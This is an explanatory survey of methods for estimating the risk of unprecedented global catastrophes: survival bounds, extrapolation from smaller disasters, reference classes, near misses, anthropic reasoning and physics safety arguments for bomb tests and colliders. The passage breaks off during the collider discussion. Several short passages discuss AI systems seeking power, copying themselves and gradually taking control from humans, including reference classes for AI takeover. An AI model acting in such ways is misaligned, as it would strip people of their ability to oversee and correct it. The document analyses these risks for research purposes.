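# Assessing sudden, hard-to-reverse global catastrophes that have no historical precedent

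## What counts as an unprecedented global catastrophe, and why it is hard to assess

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks the systems people depend on, such as food supply, energy and government. A full nuclear war or a pandemic many times deadlier than Covid-19 would qualify. Researchers try to work out how likely such events are, how much harm they would do and what would make them less likely. Some of these events have never happened. There has been no full nuclear war, for example, so researchers can't estimate its likelihood by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires.

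The field is young. The first nuclear weapons did much to make human extinction a practical worry, but the field's vocabulary came decades later. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a book he co-edited brought "global catastrophic risk" into wider use in 2008. Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents using either term in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023.

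### Definitions and thresholds

Researchers disagree about how large a "large share" is. Forecasting studies usually set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, or over 800 million deaths at today's population. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case warming, uses 25% of the population and adds a second condition, severe disruption of critical systems such as food. A horizon scan published in the journal *One Earth* in November 2026 also refers to a quarter of humanity, but it joins the two conditions with "or", according to a summary by Cremades (2026), a co-author, so a breakdown of food, energy or governance could count even if far fewer people died. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no number. Its definition, reproduced by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, covers events that would "significantly harm or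 set back human civilization" on a global scale.

The choice of threshold can also change which kinds of threat are included. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which reported in October 2026, counted any threat that it expected to take away at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100. (Covid-19 took roughly half a billion.) *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that seventeen threats met this threshold, including obesity, poor schooling and nuclear war. A total over 75 years may suit health planning, but it does not distinguish disasters that happen within a week from those that unfold over a lifetime.

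For the *One Earth* scan in 2024, 30 authors led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge instead looked for new or neglected contributors to global catastrophe, and ranked 15 of them. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems came first, weak state capacity second, and cascading failures of the food system third. By Cremades's count, five of the 15 centre on AI and six on climate change, and nearly all depend on whether institutions can respond. The experts scored issues they thought others had overlooked, so the ranking doesn't show which dangers are most likely. A well-studied danger could rank low, or be missing, and still be more likely than one near the top.

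An existential catastrophe is worse than a global one. It means either human extinction or, in a definition quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the second outcome. Civilisation might collapse with no capacity left to restore it, or humanity might permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, possibly while living in comfort. The US Act uses "existential" for extinction only, so two estimates of "existential risk" may not refer to the same outcome.

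A global catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. An event that killed a quarter of humanity would leave about six billion people alive. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave the few survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Collapse means a large and fairly rapid loss of population, production or social organisation. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that any claim of collapse needs a variable that declines and a threshold below which basic functions fail. Observers can't check a prediction of collapse unless it names both. The definition should leave open whether a society recovers, since that is a separate question with its own evidence. *Climate Endgame* instead includes an "enduring" loss in its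 definition of societal collapse.

### No precedent, sudden, irreversible

Published lists of global risks group very different dangers together. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers asteroids and weapons of mass destruction alongside climate change and biodiversity loss. Three properties make such events hard to assess, and writers often fail to distinguish them. An event may be unprecedented, meaning that there are no past cases of the same kind and scale from which to calculate a frequency. It may be sudden, so that the harm happens faster than anyone can correct it. It may also be irreversible. Four cases show how far an event can have one of these properties without the others.

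A large asteroid impact would be very sudden, and a big enough one could be irreversible for humanity, but impacts do have precedents. Astronomers use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often objects of a given size strike the Earth, and the Lancet Commission left asteroids off its list because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. However, no large impact has ever struck a civilisation that depends on farming and trade. Even for asteroids, then, the record helps estimate how often impacts happen but not how a large one would affect such a civilisation.

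The United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan in 1945, but there has never been a full-scale nuclear war, so past cases cannot show how often one would occur. Such a war might last hours. It is much less clear whether the damage would be permanent, because most of the deaths could come afterwards from famine, and would depend on harvests, food stocks and trade. The Lancet Commission sees a "non-zero" risk of extinction from nuclear war, which does not mean that extinction would be the usual result.

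Climate damage builds up visibly over decades, but parts of it may still be irreversible. *Catastrophic Climate Change* (2025), the climate chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's report, puts coral reefs already past their tipping point, the threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it to a different state. Whether climate change has a precedent depends on what one compares. Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, note that the worst-case projections reach temperatures last seen in the Early Eocene, some 50 million years ago. However, there were no cities or farms then, and the projected change would undo those 50 million years of cooling within two centuries.

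Loss of control over AI has no precedent at full scale, though smaller failures of AI systems are common. It need not be sudden, though people often picture it that way. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route in which people hand over consequential decisions, gradually lose their own ability to act, and end up with no realistic way to take the decisions back. No single day in that process need look like a disaster. The definition here also requires the loss to be irreversible, which is hard to assess because an observer in the middle of the process could see authority shifting but could not observe that it would never shift back.

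It matters which property makes a catastrophe hard to assess, because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a telescope that detects an asteroid ten years before impact removes the problem of suddenness, but no instrument can provide the missing historical record of nuclear wars.

### What a probability means when nothing can be counted

In everyday statistics, a probability is a frequency. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecasts were good. A probability can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is that something will happen. In their review of published estimates of existential risk, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe that this second meaning dominates the field. Someone who states a degree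 of belief still has to give reasons that others can challenge, rather than just guess.

Bayes' rule governs how such a belief should change with evidence. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one analyst starts with a 10% belief that some danger is real and another with 0.1%. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first moves to about 18% and the second to about 0.2%, so their estimates still differ by a factor of about ninety. If more evidence arrived until all of it together was a million times as likely if the danger is real, both would end above 99%. In most sciences, enough evidence arrives that the starting point hardly matters. Evidence about unprecedented catastrophes is sparse, so, as Beard and colleagues stress, the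 estimates depend disproportionately on the starting beliefs.

People usually settle such disagreements by trial and error. Flying became safe partly because investigators took wrecked aircraft apart and engineers changed the next ones. This works only if the people who need the lesson survive the accident and get another attempt. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". We also learn very little about the risk from a century without catastrophe, which had a 90% chance of happening if the true risk was 10% per century and a 99.9% chance if it was 0.1%.

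### Posing the question

Much apparent disagreement about these risks comes from people answering different questions. The question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" can't be answered as worded because it leaves at least four things unspecified.

Some catastrophes fit more than one category. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic could be classed as an AI catastrophe or a biological one. The Lancet Commission classes it as malicious use of AI. Similarly, a war started by a fault in an AI-assisted nuclear command system could be classed as an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one. Analysts who classify such cases differently will report different numbers even if they agree on how likely each event is, and anyone who adds up figures from several sources may count the same deaths twice.

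The severity threshold matters just as much. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to the review, argues that a probability estimate means little until the severity is specified. For example, the chance of any nuclear detonation in war must be at least as high as the chance of a nuclear war that kills 10% of humanity, which must be at least as high as the chance of one that causes extinction. Beard and colleagues found that some of the studies they collected did not specify severity.

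The time span also matters, because a small annual risk accumulates. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century. This calculation assumes that the annual risk doesn't change, which may well be false for a changing technology.

People most often leave out the last item, whether present efforts to reduce the risk continue. Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as assuming that people will keep reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption overstates future danger because it ignores safeguards not yet invented, though they acknowledge that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. Without some such assumption, a forecast is hard to score. If a warning frightens governments into reducing the risk, the absence of a catastrophe afterwards does not show that the warning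 was wrong.

A usable question would therefore be something like: what is the probability that, before the end of 2100, a war involving nuclear weapons kills more than 10% of the people then alive within five years of its start, if governments keep up roughly their present efforts to prevent one? This is still hard to answer, but two people who give different answers now disagree about the probability itself rather than about what the question means.

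### What published estimates rest on

In 2013, Tonn and Stiefel wrote in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. In 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox published a broader survey of 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the estimates by method and rated each method from Very Low to High on how well it uses the little evidence there is (rigour), how it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could apply it (accessibility), and whether its results help with policy and communication (utility).

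| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
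| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best on every criterion, and the best methods overall are the hardest to use. At the time of the review, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. Of the 66 sources reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an argument. The reviewers also found that researchers kept repeating poorly made estimates when better ones existed, and that many authors left out their uncertainty or their reasoning. The reviewers thought these authors did so mainly to protect their reputations.

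The ratings are the reviewers' informal judgements, and they marked several as doubtful, so a one-step difference in the table should not carry much weight. The finding about bare opinion is more reliable because it rests on what the sources contain. It is only partly out of date. The review noted that no superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) had yet tackled human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to 89 of them and 80 subject experts. Anderson reports that in 2026 the Lancet Commission, with no historical record to model, still relied on their answers. Baum adds that better analyses will need large investments and should serve actual decisions.

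The table also lists the methods roughly in the order an analyst would try them. Analysts start with the past, by counting similar events, extrapolating from small disasters to large ones, or making a general argument about humanity's place in history. For a few hazards, such as particle-physics experiments, known science may limit what can happen. Where neither approach is enough, analysts break the event into steps, using a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce it) or a Bayesian network, which can also represent how the steps depend on one another. They can also test whether a system is prone to sudden change, and simulate it as a whole. Whether humanity would recover has to be assessed separately, because the review covered only how likely hazards are, not how severe. Where models are inadequate, analysts can use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure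 for drawing probabilities from experts and combining them. For AI, researchers can also experiment on existing systems and look for early signs of the failures they fear. The last step is deciding what to do, often under deep uncertainty, which means that analysts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

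## What the past can say about events that have never happened

The past offers indirect evidence about catastrophes that have never happened: humanity's long survival, the frequency of smaller disasters, the extinction of other species, and crises that nearly became much worse. Analysts can estimate a probability from each of these, but every method assumes something about how the past resembles the future. They also disagree about whether survivors can trust the record at all, since no one would be alive to read a record that included human extinction.

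### Bounds from survival

Suppose humanity faces the same small chance m of extinction every year. It survives one year with probability 1 − m, two years with probability (1 − m)², and so on:

chance of surviving T years = (1 − m)ᵀ

We can't calculate m from this, but we can find values of m that would have made our survival very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the idea to *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 6 in 10 million, so they treat higher rates as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the evidence against that rate is weaker. A longer survival record gives a lower limit. For the genus *Homo*, which is about two million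 years old, the same one-in-ten standard gives 1 in 870,000 a year.

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The one-in-ten figure is the chance of surviving if the risk is 1 in 87,000. This differs from the chance that the risk is that high, which would also depend on one's starting belief about the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the limits against other records. Even the highest of the typical extinction rates they found for mammals, about 1.8 per million species-years, is well below 1 in 87,000 a year. The lifespans of other human species, with a median of 620,000 years in the fossil record, also imply a rate below that limit, as does the frequency of mass extinctions, about one every 30 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen more often than once every 87,000 years (one recent estimate is every 17,000 years), but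 they evidently don't each kill everybody. Toba, the most severe eruption of the past two million years, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk has stayed the same or fallen, so it covers only natural causes. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty of the 200,000 years it uses. Applying the one-in-ten standard to eighty years without a full nuclear war rules out only risks above about 1 in 35 a year, and almost nobody thought the risk was that high. That limit is also for war, and the record doesn't show how many such wars would end in extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. At those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand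 caused extinction (their assumption, for illustration), the extinction risk in 1962 alone was at least four times the 1-in-14,000 limit.

The limit still helps a little in mixed cases, such as a natural disease that modern travel could spread much further than in the past. Someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest limit. That claim is specific enough for epidemiologists to debate.

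### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Disasters that fall short of the threshold for a global catastrophe are common enough to count. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. To get from there to events that kill 10%, Steinhardt used a power law, a curve on which multiplying the size of an event by a given factor always divides its frequency by the same amount:

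frequency of events of size r or more = frequency of events of size s or more × (s ÷ r)ᵃ

The larger the exponent a, the more sharply the frequency of events falls as their death toll rises. Steinhardt's data roughly fit a = 1, so events ten times as deadly happen a tenth as often. That gives a 0.2% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

The estimate depends mostly on the exponent, which is uncertain because the record is short. With 11 events, the standard error on an exponent near 1 is about 0.3, so the data are consistent with exponents from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Exponents of 0.4 and 1.6 give annual probabilities of 0.8% and 0.05%, respectively.

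The choice of curve matters even more. Some analysts prefer an exponential curve, on which each additional percentage point of deaths divides the frequency by the same amount. Beard and colleagues mention an estimate of this kind for influenza pandemics, whereas others have used power laws for biological attacks and solar flares. Suppose events that kill at least 1% happen in 2% of years, and events that kill at least 2% happen in 1% of years. Both curves can fit these two points exactly, so the points can't be used to choose between them. For events that kill at least 10%, the power law gives a frequency of 0.2% a year and the exponential gives 0.004%, a fifty-fold difference. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who compared two such results for extreme solar storms and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

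Checking a fitted curve against events outside the range used to fit it can show when the curve is failing. Extended to smaller events, Steinhardt's curve predicts that an event killing at least 0.1% of humanity will occur every five years, but the record contains one about every twelve years. Incomplete records probably explain part of the gap, since the number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer.

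Another check is to extend the curve to extinction and compare the result with how long humanity has survived. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, but at 100% deaths it gives a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving 200,000 years. So either the curve bends downwards somewhere between 10% and 100% deaths, or the hazards of the last five centuries are much more lethal than the ones our ancestors faced. We can't tell which from the smaller disasters, because we learn little from a war or plague that kills 2% of humanity about what would stop one from killing everybody.

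### Choosing a reference class

Steinhardt's extrapolation treats the next catastrophe as one more in a group of wars, famines and epidemics. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency can serve as a starting estimate. The choice of class is fairly natural for nuclear war or a pandemic but not for AI, and two attempts to find one for AI have taken different approaches.

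Steinhardt mostly asks what past catastrophes had in common. People have invented many technologies, and none has yet caused a catastrophe by the 1% standard, so being new is not enough reason to put AI above the base rate. A resemblance to past causes of catastrophe would be a reason. Those causes were mainly large natural events, self-replicating organisms whose victims had not adapted to them, and coordinated groups of people. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, developers can train them to coordinate, and they may seek power.

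Steinhardt also looks at species that humans helped to wipe out. About a third of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with the roughly 4% expected from the background extinction rate. This is unusual, because a predator that eats too much of its prey normally starves before the prey dies out. Humans could hunt a species to extinction because they ate so many other things. If the comparison with AI holds, the risk depends heavily on whether AI systems could keep running without people to build and power their computers.

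*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and derives a figure from each, covering about fifty years.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
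| Past inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's starting probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one averages the classes. The figures for AI gaining control of resources that humans now hold are higher, between 5% and 60%, partly because governments and companies already control many resources that individuals do not.

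Even within one class, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst counts. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate for threatening inventions comes from a formula that starts with a neutral prior and updates on each invention that didn't cause extinction. After n such inventions, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Seven inventions give about 6% and eighty give about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. The count depends on choices such as whether to treat all explosives as one invention or a dozen.

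Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the argument ends up where it began. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. The critics seem right about the number itself, since a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 excludes little that people in this debate believe, apart from near-certainty of doom and near-zero risk. But the reply is also right. People who think the risk is tiny are treating AI like asteroids and other alleged threats, while people who think it is large are treating it like the arrival of humans among the mammoths. They can then argue about which features of AI support each comparison, a question that more counting won't help them answer.

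### Near misses

A catastrophe that nearly happened leaves no deaths to count, so the methods above leave it out. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, argues that this throws away useful data. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017), he asks what small change would have pushed a past event towards disaster, and how likely that change was. The answers give a list of possible losses for each event and their probabilities. Combining the lists over many events gives an estimate of the risk that doesn't depend on which outcomes happened by chance.

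In December 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane because an informant had revealed the plan. Woo estimates that the informant had at least a 10% chance of failing. Because the tower was not hit, the international rules for handling hijackings did not change until September 2001.

A catastrophe can be a real risk for decades without ever happening. Suppose that over eighty years there were ten international crises, each with a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The expected number of wars would be 0.5, an average risk of about 0.6% a year, but there would be a 60% chance of no war at all. In that case, someone who counted only wars would find none and miss the risk that the crises had carried.

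The 5% is hard to estimate because a crisis that ended peacefully is evidence both that dangerous situations arise and that something stopped the escalation. The near miss should raise our estimate of the risk if it ended peacefully by luck, but might lower it if a safeguard worked and would work again. Analysts have to judge which it was in each case, and the accuracy of their estimate depends on that judgement.

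The method is easier to defend as a way of finding scenarios that nobody had thought of. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Woo describes a procedure for a group of analysts. They start with a real event and take turns suggesting a change that would have made the loss slightly worse, perhaps by 10%, until nobody can think of another plausible one. Woo reaches the attacks of 11 September 2001 in four steps. In 1999 an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed a plane into the Atlantic after leaving New York. The loss would have been worse if the plane had come down near the coast and killed people in boats, worse again if it had hit Queens, and worse still if the pilot had turned back and aimed at a skyscraper. According to an aide, Osama bin Laden had much the same thought when he heard about the crash.

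Woo also discusses the 2011 Japanese earthquake, which reached magnitude 9. A leading seismologist had put the maximum for the region at 8.2, and no hazard model for the area allowed for a 9. But an earthquake in 869 had left tsunami deposits across three prefectures, and researchers now think it reached at least 8.6. Had modelers asked whether that earthquake could have been somewhat larger, they would have considered a magnitude 9. In *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, Woo and Johnson similarly argue that imagining a worse version of the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, would have left the world better prepared for Covid-19.

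All of these examples come from people who already knew the outcome. A group starting from the 1999 crash could also have imagined dozens of disasters that never happened, and we don't know how many false leads the procedure produces for each real one. Still, a false lead takes only an afternoon to discuss, and missing a real one is probably the more common mistake. Near misses far outnumber disasters, as *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* points out, but they get much less attention because nothing bad happened.

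### Whether survivors can trust the record

Records of past disasters can't include any that would have left nobody alive to read them. Researchers call the resulting distortion an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes us underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes that could have wiped us out.

Their main example is a huge volcanic eruption. Imagine 100 planets like ours, on each of which there is a 50% chance of an eruption in some period and a 10% chance that intelligent life survives one. Fifty planets have no eruption. The other fifty have one, and life survives on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with observers, and only 5 of the 55, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the frequency that survivors find. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance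 of surviving it, the ratio is

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events certain to kill everyone. They apply the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and giant solar flares, to the extent that estimates depend on traces found on Earth. The problem is smaller where other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star by observing the stars around us, without relying on Earth's history.

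Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already found a way round the problem for events that would permanently sterilise a planet. They used the date when the Earth formed. If something sterilised each region of space every few hundred million years, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, because a planet that formed late would need its region to have escaped sterilisation for much longer. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

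Tegmark and Bostrom used how late Earth formed to estimate how often such catastrophes could happen. They took an existing model of when habitable planets form and multiplied the share that formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives that long if catastrophes come every τ years on average. The time that observers take to evolve after a planet forms is unknown, but it cancels out of the calculation. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours, and at 1.1 billion years only 0.1% would. They therefore put the rate at no more than about one per billion years. This limit does not cover nuclear war or engineered diseases, which depend on what humans do. It is relevant to collider safety, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally.

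Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, claims there was no bias to avoid. Thomas grants that nobody can find a fatal eruption in their own past, and that if the true chance is one half, survivors will typically find a lower frequency. But Thomas argues that someone who finds a frequency of 1 in 11 should not revise it upwards, because their survival is a sign that deadly eruptions are probably rare.

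A small example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose life on a planet has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

- Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the anthropic shadow.
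- Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 70.

We would also get a factor of seventy by ignoring the deaths and treating the eruptions as coin flips. The factors match because, once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that life survived all of them depends only on how deadly eruptions are, not on how often they happen. Thomas concludes that the observed frequency is a fair guide, and that the 5.5 comes from neglecting a base rate.

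Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that we aren't entitled to count our survival as evidence, since we could never have observed anything else. Thomas answers with a Martian called Jill, who watches the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen life on Earth die out, so she can treat its long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling called Jack has the same historical information. The only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could affect how likely fatal eruptions are. Thomas argues that people should judge by the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

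Philosophers disagree about how your own existence should affect your beliefs. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies both to a Cold War example, in which a cold war is initially equally likely to carry a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. After humanity survives one, both assumptions give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, whereas the anthropic shadow argument would leave the odds even. The shift is this large only because the two risks are so far apart. If they were 20% and 10%, the odds would move only from even to 9 to 8. The shadow argument needs a more specific assumption, such as that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of history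 on many other planets. It isn't clear why we should do that, or what "the same stage" would mean for aliens.

Thomas's argument is stronger, but it changes estimates of natural extinction risk less than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how their limits would change if our species had needed a long time to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the limits rose by less than a factor of two. The record became useless only if this development almost always took close to 200,000 years. They find that implausible because some groups in Africa showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even this correction is unnecessary. Likewise, Tegmark and Bostrom's figure of 2.5 billion years, at their 95% standard, rises to about 4.5 billion if one simply uses the time the universe has lasted without destroying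 us.

The self-sampling assumption also leads to the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate humanity's future from our position in history alone. Suppose it is equally likely at the start that there will be a billion humans in total or a trillion, and you learn that you are number 45,639,104. A random human is a thousand times as likely to have that number if there are only a billion, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter future. The self-indication assumption makes the larger population a thousand times as likely at the start, which cancels this effect. Published versions of the argument disagree widely. Beard and colleagues found one that gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years and another that gives a 20% chance that it will not survive this century, while *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a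 year. None of these figures is based on evidence about any actual hazard. At most they can supply a prior, or starting belief, and anyone who uses one should state which assumption about observers it depends on.

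## Safety arguments from physics, and the chance that they are wrong

To assess whether a planned act, such as a bomb test or a physics experiment, could destroy the world, physicists look for a well-tested law that the feared process would break, or for evidence that much the same process has occurred naturally many times without disaster. Such arguments can support much lower probabilities than historical records can, sometimes one in a billion or less. At that level, though, a mistake in the argument may be far more likely than the catastrophe.

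### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller pointed out that a bomb would heat the air to temperatures never before seen on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei might then fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction could not happen.

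Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain it in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Air can keep burning only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it. To estimate the supply, the three physicists assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that the main reaction could give. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in the more pessimistic of two calculations they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. The hot air loses energy mainly through X-rays, which electrons give off as they scatter. These X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

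The energy lost exceeded the energy supplied at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of loss to supply the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. A self-sustaining reaction would need a ball of air about 57 metres in radius at that temperature, and heating it would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first atomic bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Light leaving so large a fireball would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

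Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. That support came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei very rarely fuse. The largest bomb ever tested, in 1961, was about 2,500 times as powerful as the first and did not ignite the atmosphere.

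A popular version of this story, in which the scientists knowingly risked a global catastrophe, relies on a calculation of which there is no sign. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a magazine in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no risk estimate in the 1946 report, nor any result from which to derive one. When Kent asked Hans Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

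Compton may not have given Buck the figure. Kent infers that he did because Compton never corrected the article. But Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. At most, the figure shows what risk one senior scientist thought acceptable, not how large the risk was.

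### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Colliders raise the same question about less familiar physics. In 1999 there was public alarm about RHIC, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that collides gold nuclei. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to report on possible disasters, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The four, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three dangers:

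- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.
- It might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
- It might create a dangerous "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks and could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, provide a natural experiment. They have been colliding with each other and with everything else for billions of years. For the danger to empty space, the comparison takes one line:

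2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions ÷ 10⁴⁷ similar natural collisions = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Jaffe and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the probability of disaster at RHIC. (Tegmark and Bostrom designed their estimate to avoid the observation selection effect that this limit ignores.)

The comparison is harder for strangelets. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times. If one of those collisions had left a dangerous strangelet there, the Moon would now consist of strange matter. But the Moon is a stationary target, so a strangelet created there would move fast and might break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

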